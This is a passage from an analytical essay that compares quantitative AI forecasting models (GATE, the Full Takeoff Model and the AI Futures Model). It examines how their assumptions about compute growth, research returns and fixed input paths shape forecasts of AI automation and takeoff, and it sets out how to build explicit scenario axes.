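where θ is a constant. The defaults are λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, so in steady growth software efficiency grows 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.44, times as fast as spending. GATE starts with software efficiency roughly doubling each year. To maintain that pace, software research spending would have to grow almost fivefold a year. The model also sets a ceiling on software efficiency, and progress slows as it approaches. Progress at today's rate is therefore not the default in GATE, although a user who looks only at the starting rate might think it was.

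Chips become more expensive when the planner buys them quickly, to reflect the difficulty of expanding factories and supply chains. If the planner adds new compute equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in a year, it costs

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

times the ordinary price. The defaults are a = 2 years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory, and χ = 4, which GATE's developers chose to be much steeper than the usual value of 2 for ordinary capital. Adding 10% to the stock then costs about 1.3 times the ordinary price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling the stock costs ten times.

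GATE's default chip supply is far less flexible than the real one has been. In 2025 the world added about twice as much AI compute as it had at the start of the year. Under the default formula, that expansion would have been priced at 39 times the ordinary cost, but buyers paid nothing close to that.

The automation module starts with AI able to perform 10% of tasks. Once effective training compute passes about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP, this share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, reaching 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. Using more compute to run the AI can partly make up for a smaller training run. With the default settings, using 100,000 times more compute per task has the same effect as about 300 times more training compute.

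Epoch AI's announcement of its GATE model (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, and that growth during automation may be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. The model's planner spends heavily before AI earns much because it anticipates AI's later value. With the default settings, AI development immediately receives 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI called unrealistic. The largest cloud companies' projected capital spending for 2026 is less than 1% of world output.

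That result arises partly because the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually automate every task, and counts benefits that would go to a real company's competitors and customers. Optional add-ons weaken these assumptions. One makes the planner act as if research were less productive, by a factor of eight by default, to imitate companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation will go.

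Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model's outputs are forecasts conditional on its structure and inputs, not Epoch AI's own predictions. It considers the broad patterns more useful than the numbers. The borrowing that now pays for data centres gives some support to the pattern of large investment ahead of revenue, but the amount of investment GATE forecasts has no support.

### What the forecaster still chooses

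Both models calculate investment and progress, but they start from quantities that they can't calculate.

| What the forecaster sets | Full Takeoff Model, best guess | GATE, default |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to automate every task | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP |
| Distance to full automation | Four orders of magnitude from 20% of tasks | About six orders of magnitude from 10% of tasks |
| What makes investment rise | Passing 6% of tasks, then fixed growth rates | A planner's preferences and beliefs |
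| What limits investment | Caps of 1% of world output each on the largest training run and on hardware research | Rising costs of fast expansion |
| Doublings of FLOP per dollar from each doubling of research | 5 | 1.8 |
| Doublings of software efficiency from each doubling of research | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| General productivity outside AI | Grows on a fixed schedule | Constant |

The numbers in the two rows on research returns aren't directly comparable, because Davidson's model measures research as cumulative effort and GATE measures it as yearly spending.

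A forecaster might expect compute growth to fall from 4x to 2x a year after 2028 because investors lose patience. In a model with fixed rates, they enter the new rate directly, and anyone can see the assumption. In the Full Takeoff Model, they have to raise the wake-up threshold, lower the growth rates that follow it, or tighten a cap. In GATE, they could make the planner less patient or chips harder to buy quickly. These settings are also assumptions about what investors and suppliers will do, but they are harder to recognise as such.

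Calculating investment helps by excluding combinations of outcomes that make little sense. In a fixed-rate model, AI can become worth trillions of dollars a year while spending on it stays flat. This can't happen in the Full Takeoff Model, where automation raises world output and passing the threshold raises investment. The model's answers are therefore more consistent with each other, though not necessarily more accurate.

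Some scenarios are hard to produce with any settings. In the Full Takeoff Model, investment keeps growing after wake-up until it reaches a cap, so the model has no investment boom followed by a crash. GATE's planner can account for the possibility that automation will stall at, say, 60% of tasks, but even the uncertainty add-on assumes that AI eventually automates everything, so a user can't simulate a stall and see how investment responds.

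The most influential inputs are also among the least certain. Davidson found that the compute requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap. Lowering the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date in his report from 2043 to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

### When AI does the research, does compute still matter?

The models also have to specify how researchers and experiment compute combine to produce algorithmic progress. The Full Takeoff Model includes experiment compute as a separate input. In GATE, money is the only research input, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't slow algorithmic progress unless it reduces research spending. This choice matters a great deal once AI can supply almost unlimited research labour while compute growth slows, though it matters little while researchers and compute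 grow together.

Economists often describe such combinations with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weight on experiment compute K and research labour L, the combined research input is

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ).

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and F approaches a ceiling of K × 2^(−1 ÷ ρ), which only more compute can raise. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^½ × L^½, which has no ceiling. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is below 1 when there is a ceiling.

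The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased while experiment compute stayed the same, assuming the pace of progress is proportional to F.

| ρ | Elasticity | 4 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.6x | 2x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 1 | 2x | 32x | no limit |

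If ρ is clearly negative, automating research gives research input a one-off boost, after which it grows only as fast as experiment compute. A compute slowdown then slows algorithmic progress as much as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. With their value of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, a 5.7-fold boost eventually makes algorithms only about five times better than they would otherwise have been.

Epoch AI researchers used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. At that value, they argued, an explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

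Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), objecting first to the data. Studies of manufacturing typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well. Estimates of ρ are higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and AI systems might reorganise research in days.

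Davidson also argued that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they halve it, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. One objection is that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. He pointed out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, but algorithmic progress has not slowed.

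His remaining argument relies on judgement. A ρ of −0.4 implies that even unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up AI research only about sixfold, and after talking to AI researchers he considered any limit below tenfold implausible. Superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He concluded that ρ was probably between −0.2 and 0, and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware.

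Davidson thought values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 would give similar results until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests the results differ sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, a ρ of 0 already gives three times the speed that −0.2 does.

Recent data can't settle how much extra labour could speed up progress, because the curves for different values of ρ are nearly identical over the range researchers have observed. With four times the labour, progress speeds up 1.8x if ρ is −0.4 and 2x if it is 0. Davidson's argument from Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up counts against values near −1, which cap the gain at about 2x, but it is little help in deciding whether the cap is 6x, 30x or nonexistent.

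### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

Even without a ceiling, AI research may not accelerate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case where ρ is zero and write the research input as

F = K^ε × L^(1 − ε),

where ε is the share of research spending that goes to compute. They estimate that it is about two-thirds. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to software efficiency A. Putting this into the ideas production function with K held constant gives

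g(A) ∝ A^((1 − ε) × λ − β).

Progress accelerates only if the exponent is positive, which requires (1 − ε) × λ ÷ β to be greater than 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated λ ÷ β by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, they used logarithmic growth rates of 1.1 for software, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff:

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95.

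Multiplying by one-third gives about 0.32, well below the threshold. The feedback loop then dies out, and in the long run algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. A compute slowdown still limits progress in this case, even though labour and compute can replace each other fairly well.

Davidson's point that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments changes this calculation. If they reduce it as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, effective K and L both grow in proportion to A. The share ε then drops out, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ ÷ β > 1. The estimate of 0.95 is so close to 1 that a small error in it could change whether the condition is met.

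Ho and Whitfill don't think the data can support such precision. They also estimated λ ÷ β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. The central estimates were above 1, but the uncertainty ranges extended below 1. Counting only language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came from image recognition. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute misses academic research. Including academia would probably raise the estimated returns, because its inputs have grown more slowly.

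The output data are just as limited, with only an average growth rate for software efficiency and no yearly series. The equation comes from studies of whole economies, whose research inputs grow a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend comparing researchers who have different compute budgets and testing whether algorithms found in small training runs also work in large ones. They admit that the second study may need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

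Until such experiments exist, some models assume an answer. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds experiment compute constant after AI automates research, while research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. In this scenario, all further progress comes from software, and the result depends almost entirely on the returns to research.

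### Limits on working in parallel

Research could also slow down even when both labour and compute are plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. He gives the example of a robot factory that no number of today's engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

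The Full Takeoff Model includes a penalty for adding researchers in parallel, and Davidson ranked this penalty third among the inputs that affect takeoff speed. It reduces the benefit of each doubling of researchers but never removes it, so enough researchers can still produce any speed of progress. Trammell proposes that this speed has a ceiling at any given time, set by "parallelization technology", his term for the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example.

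Trammell sees two reasons why AI research would run into such a ceiling. Training a model involves calculations that have to happen in sequence, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any one sequence finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They would probably coordinate better than people, because they can share code, records and the same starting knowledge, but he expects that advantage to be a large one-time gain.

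Progress after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If the ceiling keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation raises the rate of progress, but the rate doesn't keep rising. In that case, λ ÷ β above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion.

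This also changes what a compute slowdown would do. In Trammell's model, either the raw inputs or the ability to coordinate them limits research, whichever is scarcer. If coordination is the limit, a slowdown that somewhat reduced experiment compute would barely slow algorithmic progress, although it would still slow the growth of training runs.

Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time. Researchers could see at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the time short would help separate crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Past data on research mix the two effects.

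## How a baseline can contain an unstated scenario

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE calculate how investment responds to AI's success. The AI Futures Model calculates research progress in a similar way, but it takes the growth of compute and research staff from paths its builders set in advance. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, released the model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The model's website displays default dates for several AI milestones, and those dates depend on assumptions about what investors, governments and researchers will do over the coming decades. The builders stated only some of these assumptions at first, but they have since published their corrections in unusual detail, so readers can trace how the others entered the model.

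### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates one leading AI company. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and the discussion below it describe, it repeats these steps:

1. Read the company's total compute from a fixed path and divide it, in fixed shares, among training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
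3. Use effective compute to work out what share of coding tasks AI can do, and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them.
4. Combine human and AI coding labour with experiment compute to get the rate of useful experiments, and multiply this by research taste to get research effort.
5. Use research effort to raise software efficiency, with an ideas production function like the one Whitfill and colleagues use, and return to step 2.

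The main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. To estimate the effective compute an AC would take, the builders extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the task length they thought an AC would need to handle. In August 2026 they added two methods, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers and one that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue.

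After AC, the model tracks progress to superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In the model, takeoff is the time from AC to superintelligence.

### The paths for compute and staff

Eli Lifland, one of the builders, explained the input paths in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything, does not arrive soon, he expects growth in compute to slow sharply within a few years because investment and chip production can't keep growing at recent rates. He expects staff growth to slow similarly. He recalled that Anthropic's research workforce had been growing perhaps threefold a year, a rate that could not continue into the 2030s.

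Thomas Kwa of METR gives approximate figures in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. His compute path follows that model's after 2030, and he estimated the staff path himself.

| Period | Growth in compute per year | Growth in human research labour per year |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2029 | 2.6x | 2x |
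| 2030 | 2x | 1.1x |
| 2040 | about 1.7x | 1.1x |
| 2050 | about 1.5x | 1.1x |
| 2058 | 1.25x | 1.1x |

On this path compute grows about 550-fold between 2030 and 2040. At a steady 2.6x a year it would grow about 14,000-fold.

The table implies a scenario in which AI companies keep expanding quickly until the end of the 2020s, and growth then eases over three decades. Funding never stalls, so compute growth never drops abruptly to the 1.4x a year that Nesov expected in that case. Automated factories and chip designers never speed growth up again either. The starting rate of 2.6x a year also implies that the leading company grows at close to the industry's pace, so its share of the world's chips rises little or not at all. By comparison, OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while new AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5x a year.

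Lifland's reason for the slowdown was also conditional on AI not having automated much by then, but the model applies the same path to every simulation, including those with short timelines, where the slowdown is harder to justify. In a run where AC arrives in 2028, for example, compute growth still slows around 2030, when AI would be doing most of the coding at the leading company and possibly earning enormous sums.

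The paths also widen the range of possible dates. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that compute and staff grow more slowly the further out the model projects. If AC needs somewhat more progress than expected, the extra progress comes more slowly, which stretches the late end of the distribution.

Kwa gave compute and staff a single path each but drew the other parameters at random from ranges. The resulting spread of dates therefore reflects uncertainty about research returns and automation, but not about how fast companies will buy chips. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress was deliberately slowed or hit a wall. By a wall he meant something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no architectural breakthroughs, and no new ways for companies to spend resources usefully. His baseline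 already includes the first of these conditions.

### Why the forecast moved by five years

*AI 2027* came with a simpler timelines model, which forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. This milestone is more demanding than AC. It is equivalent to a company's whole coding staff if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. With median parameters, the older model's forecast was January 2027 and the new model's is December 2031. The builders attribute the roughly five-year difference to four kinds of change.

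| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI with research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

These figures are rough, and because the changes affect one another, calculating them in a different order would probably divide the five years differently. Still, little of the shift came from observed AI progress. About 0.6 years came from horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than the builders had expected, and the rest came mostly from changes to the model and to the builders' judgements. The year of delay from compute and staff came from a revised projection, since the companies had not yet slowed down.

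Someone who saw only the two dates could easily conclude that AI had fallen years behind schedule. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, who also helped build the model, complain that several newspapers made a related mistake by comparing the year the forecasters had once thought most likely with the new model's median. Newspapers including the Guardian and the Washington Post also attributed the website's default dates to Kokotajlo, although the site said they used Lifland's parameters. The builders then switched the default to Kokotajlo's parameters, which give an earlier AC, so the date on the site's front page moved although neither forecaster had changed his mind.

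### A condition nobody had stated

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually happen or when they would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. The project admitted that its forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and that some had explicitly assumed there would be none. It decided that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes government action to slow it.

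The distinction changes the probability a reader should assign. The August model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident. Suppose a reader accepts the 60% but thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will delay AC past that date. The unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, so AC by then is slightly less likely than not. The reader can make this correction only if the forecaster has said that the 60% leaves out government action.

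The delay could be long. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The forecast is conditional on what is "technically feasible", but the reasons the builders give for slower input growth include limits on investment and recruitment as well as on chips and energy. An investor's refusal to fund a data centre is no more a technical obstacle than a regulator's ban on it. Taken literally, the condition would have companies spending as much as suppliers could absorb, which would probably put compute growth above the default path. The forecast therefore assumes no political slowdown but still includes a financial one.

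### Input paths that go out of date

A path with dates is someone's best guess from a particular month. The builders revise their forecasts several times a year, but not every part each time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had lowered their estimates of the current doubling time of time horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The listed changes did not include the compute or staff paths.

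In August, Halstead wrote that the paths were rough and that nobody had updated them since December. Since then, he had become more optimistic about AI capital spending, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had more than tripled. The forecast was dated August and used the newest capability data, but its assumptions about money were eight months old.

The effect on the date is less obvious than it seems, because the builders use the paths twice. They first use them to convert the time-horizon trend from calendar time into effective compute, which tells them how much more effective compute AC requires. Then they use them again to work out when the company will have that much. Suppose the horizon would reach the AC requirement in T years at today's pace. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year now and by h in future, the gap is T × g, and the time to close it is

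T × g ÷ h.

If the builders underestimate g and h by the same proportion, the errors cancel. The forecast depends on how much growth slows relative to today. (This leaves out the builders' assumption that later doublings of the horizon get easier.)

An outdated compute path distorts a forecast most when it puts the slowdown in the wrong year. A target might be four years away at today's pace. If growth in effective compute falls to two-thirds of today's rate after two years, the remaining progress takes three years instead of two, and the target arrives in five years. If an investment boom postpones the slowdown by two years, the target arrives in four. A few quarters of unexpectedly high spending could plausibly shift the slowdown by that much.

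An approximation in the code also went out of date. To simplify the calculation, the builders had treated today's rate of progress as if AI gave researchers no help. This was nearly true when they adopted it but became less true as AI systems started to speed up the work. Keeping it would have made the model underestimate how much effective compute lay behind recent capability gains, and so predict AC too early. The August version removes the approximation.

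### Quantities held constant

Holding a quantity fixed is an assumption about it, though it can look like the absence of one. The AI Futures Model divides the company's compute among training, experiments and AI coders in constant shares. Companies do change these shares, and *AI 2027*'s own compute forecast had the leading company raising its experiment share from 5% to 35% in under three years.

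Suppose a company's total compute grows 2.6x a year. If the share used for experiments stays fixed, experiment compute also grows 2.6x a year. If the company instead raises that share from 10% to 30% over three years, experiment compute grows about 3.75x a year. Algorithms then improve faster, but the company has smaller training runs or fewer AI coders than it would with fixed shares. A company whose AI had just made coding nearly free would have strong reasons to reconsider how it divides its compute.

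A reader asked why the model didn't have the company choose the best division of compute between experiments and training. One of the builders replied that they had expected this to affect the results less than other things, and that "optimal" was hard to define. If the company wants as much effective compute as possible at the end of the year, the best plan is to spend everything on experiments until a certain day and then switch entirely to training, which seemed unnatural. Fixed shares are a defensible simplification, but they represent a company that doesn't change how it divides its compute in response to automation.

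Another implicit assumption is that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, since the model has no separate term for data. Lifland thinks data could be more or less of a bottleneck than this implies, and guesses that including it would lengthen timelines a bit. In December 2025 he put his own median for AC at mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the late 2030 shown in the model's output, partly for this reason but more because of possible unknown errors in the model.

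A third constant matters more than either. The builders assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before, by a constant factor q. If the first doubling takes D orders of magnitude, then infinitely many doublings take

D + qD + q²D + … = D ÷ (1 − q).

For any q below 1 this total is finite, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. If the first doubling takes four months and effective compute grows steadily, this happens after 40 months when q is 0.9 and after 33 years when q is 0.99. When q is 1, the horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Kwa found that changing q alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049, far more than the one year that slower input paths contributed to the revision.

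Lifland argues for a q below 1 because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which means an infinite horizon. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one. He set q mainly by judging how hard such jumps would be, and gave some weight to how well it fit past data. A reader who works in physics objected that a finite system can't have an infinite horizon, and that an AI could be superhuman with a horizon of ten years, since no human engineer does more than about that much work in a career. One of the model's builders called this view reasonable and said users can represent it by setting q to 1 and lowering the horizon that AC requires.

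Even a "current" rate can include a forecast. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about 10x a year for several years, but the builders' revenue method uses 5x to 7x as the present growth rate because they expect growth to slow soon. They explain this in the August update, but someone who saw only the parameter would probably take it for a measurement.

### Missing terms

The older timelines model had no term for diminishing returns to software research. It implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled researchers' productivity, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. Its builders say they hadn't realised they were assuming this. No parameter represented the assumption, so nobody could find it by checking the settings.

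The size of the error can be worked out from the ideas production function. Suppose that software efficiency S normally grows 3x a year, and that AI permanently doubles research effort. Without diminishing returns, S grows 9x a year, and after three years it is 27 times what it would have been. With diminishing returns, growth follows

g(S) ∝ research effort ÷ S^β.

The growth rate of S doubles at first, then returns to its usual level once S^β has also doubled relative to its old path. By then S is 2^(1 ÷ β) times as high as it would have been, which is between 2 and about 10 times for the values of β that Kwa uses (0.3 to 1). Omitting the term had turned this one-off gain into a permanent increase in the growth rate.

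The older model also treated labour as the only input to software research, leaving out experiment compute. In that model, a company with enough automated coders could speed up its research without buying any chips. Whitfill and colleagues made the reverse simplification, but stated which futures it ruled out.

The separate takeoff model in *AI 2027* held compute constant. The new model includes growth in compute during takeoff, but not any extra growth caused by AI designing better chips, running chip factories or expanding the wider economy. The builders acknowledge this omission and correct for it by hand. Partly for this reason, Lifland raised the chance that superintelligence follows AC within three years from the model's 43% to 60% in December. Halstead thinks that including hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. In August he gave each simulated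 takeoff a maximum length, drawn at random from two, five or ten years or no maximum. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, to allow for research steps that extra labour cannot speed up.

The terms missing from the older model made its dates too early. The new model leaves out hardware automation, which probably makes its long takeoffs too long. Leaving something out doesn't reliably make a forecast cautious, though modellers often describe the result as conservative. Kwa lists the three assumptions he considers conservative, and notes that his timelines are shorter because his model lets labour and compute substitute for each other more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

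### How a later date brings a slower takeoff

Because the input paths are tied to calendar dates, moving one milestone changes what happens after it. A commenter noticed this by adjusting q. Takeoff lasted 2.7 years with q at 0.90 and more than four years with q at 1.00. This was puzzling because the time horizon only sets the AC requirement in the model and should not directly affect later progress.

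One of the builders suspected that slower compute growth was the cause. If AC arrives later, takeoff happens when compute is growing more slowly. Compute matters especially at that stage because a shortage of experiment compute increasingly limits research once AI has automated coding. The builder tested the explanation by delaying AC to around 2040 in several ways.

| Change to the settings | AC arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Takeoff |
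|---|---|---|---|
| q raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time of the horizon raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Horizon required for AC raised to its maximum, q set to 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| The same, with a present doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

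Takeoff took about four years whichever parameter caused the delay. This supports the idea that takeoff length depends on when AC arrives and not on why it is late, but it doesn't show that compute growth is the only reason for that pattern. The builder has since added that a later AC also means a higher effective-compute requirement, which stretches the automation curve and leaves AI coders less efficient when takeoff begins. He guessed that compute growth mattered more but hadn't checked. Running the same tests with compute growing at a constant rate after 2030 would separate the two effects.

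Someone might think that AC will come late because coding agents are unreliable, and so raise the horizon that AC requires. The model then gives a later date and a slower takeoff. The user can easily miss that the slower takeoff comes partly from the compute path, about which they expressed no opinion.

Kokotajlo doubts that a later AC would mean a slower takeoff. He finds it plausible that takeoff would be extremely fast on long timelines, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to reach AC would probably also use compute inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for improvement. In the model, slower growth in compute during takeoff outweighs the larger stock that companies start with. It is an open question which effect is larger in reality, so a user who accepts the default is assuming that the slower growth matters more.

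The builders also have a reason for the link that doesn't depend on the calendar date. If AC arrives soon, that suggests each unit of compute and research effort produces a lot of capability, so the next steps should also be quick. They built some of this correlation directly into the parameters, so the link is partly an assumption and isn't independent evidence that slow timelines would be safer.

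### The case for explicit guesses

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which users can change. Its builders argue that any forecaster has to weigh the same considerations, and that a model makes the weighing explicit. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust the model very much, but trusted no other single method more.

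The model's history gives this defence some support. The builders could find the missing diminishing returns because they had written down the old model. When a commenter reported that moving one slider had lengthened takeoff, one of the builders could look for the cause by changing other settings. If an expert had just announced "around 2030", there would have been no settings to change or equations to check.

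The defence works best for assumptions that have a setting. A user who disagrees about q can change it, but can't change a missing term or a condition that the builders haven't mentioned. The number of settings is also a problem. Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with 8 in his own model. A commenter found the 33 overwhelming and said that they required trusting whoever had estimated them. The builders pointed to the five most influential settings, which their website shows most prominently. This helps, but most people still use the default, as the newspaper coverage showed.

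Agreement between methods can also make a guess look better tested than it is. The time-horizon, coding and revenue methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that AC requires. The model then uses the same compute and staff paths to turn each requirement into a date. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for AC, and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. Their agreement is some evidence about the requirement, but it doesn't test the assumption about when compute growth slows.

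### Questions to ask of a baseline

A reader can examine most forecasts without running the model. These questions apply whether the baseline comes from a trend line or a model with dozens of parameters.

- **What would have to happen for this date to be right?** Describe the compute path in a sentence about investors, chip factories and governments. If the sentence sounds like one scenario among several, the forecast is conditional on it.
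- **Does the reason for a slowdown still hold in the year the milestone arrives?** A limit on investment that makes sense for an unprofitable industry may not apply to one that has just automated its own engineers.
- **When did someone last revise each input?** The publication date shows only when the newest one changed.
- **Which shares and ratios stay fixed, and would a company keep them fixed after the breakthrough the model predicts?**
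- **What can speed up research in this model, and what can't?** If labour, experiment compute or hardware is missing, work out whether adding it would move the date earlier or later.
- **What else changes when one setting moves the milestone by ten years?** If takeoff changes too, find out which dated path caused it.
- **Whose judgement set the default, and does that person believe the result?** Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's output before giving their own forecasts, so the date on the screen may be one that none of its builders would defend.

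## Setting out explicit scenario axes, with or without probabilities

A forecaster who finds an unstated assumption in a baseline can make it explicit by running the model with several values for it. A scenario axis is one uncertain factor varied in this way, such as how fast compute grows after 2028. Crossing two or more axes produces a grid, and each cell is a candidate scenario. The forecaster has to decide which factors deserve an axis and which cells could happen. People who build scenarios disagree most about whether to say how likely each one is.

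### Choosing the axes

A factor should be a scenario axis if informed people disagree about its value, the disagreement changes the forecast, and the factor can vary independently of the other axes.

A forecaster can estimate how much an assumption matters by dividing its highest plausible yearly growth rate by its lowest and raising the result to the power of the number of years. Estimates of chip improvement run from about 1.2x to 1.4x a year, which over four years changes the amount of compute by a factor of (1.4 ÷ 1.2)⁴, or about 1.9. Over the same period, choosing between 3x and 9x a year for algorithmic progress changes effective compute by a factor of (9 ÷ 3)⁴, or 81. The forecaster can therefore leave chip improvement at one value and make algorithmic progress a scenario axis.

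*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects how many notable models developers will train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Three of the projection's six inputs vary between scenarios: the cost of the hardware for the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and the number trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Chip price-performance and the length of training runs have the same range of values in every scenario because they affect the results much less.

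Judging whether axes are independent is harder. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, built five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They started with 25 parameters that could change a major policy or investment decision, and cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or effects of others. They kept automated AI research but removed global recession, chip shortages and data shortages, which matter mostly because they make that automation harder. They also removed job losses, which follow from how autonomous AI becomes. Keeping a cause and its effect as separate axes would have produced many combinations with the effect but not the cause.

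This selection suits policymakers better than compute forecasters because none of the nine parameters is compute growth. Someone who thinks that power shortages will halve that growth in 2029 cannot set it as a parameter and must look for the assumption in the scenario narratives.

### Crossing the axes and dropping combinations

The Centre for Future Generations turned each parameter into a yes-or-no question with a fairly precise definition. Automated AI research, for instance, means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team looked for pairs and triples of answers that didn't belong together and dropped the combinations that contained them. Planners call this procedure morphological analysis. The team gave four examples of what it dropped:

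- The United States and China escalate an AI arms race although AI can't yet automate AI research.
- One developer leads all others by at least a year, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and no international agreement exists.
- Anyone can download very powerful models, but nobody misuses them on a large scale.
- Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI share its developer's goals, but AI hasn't automated research either, so the problem is less urgent.

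These four rules, applied strictly, leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped similar ones to get about ten, then revised those with comments from 20 outside experts. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

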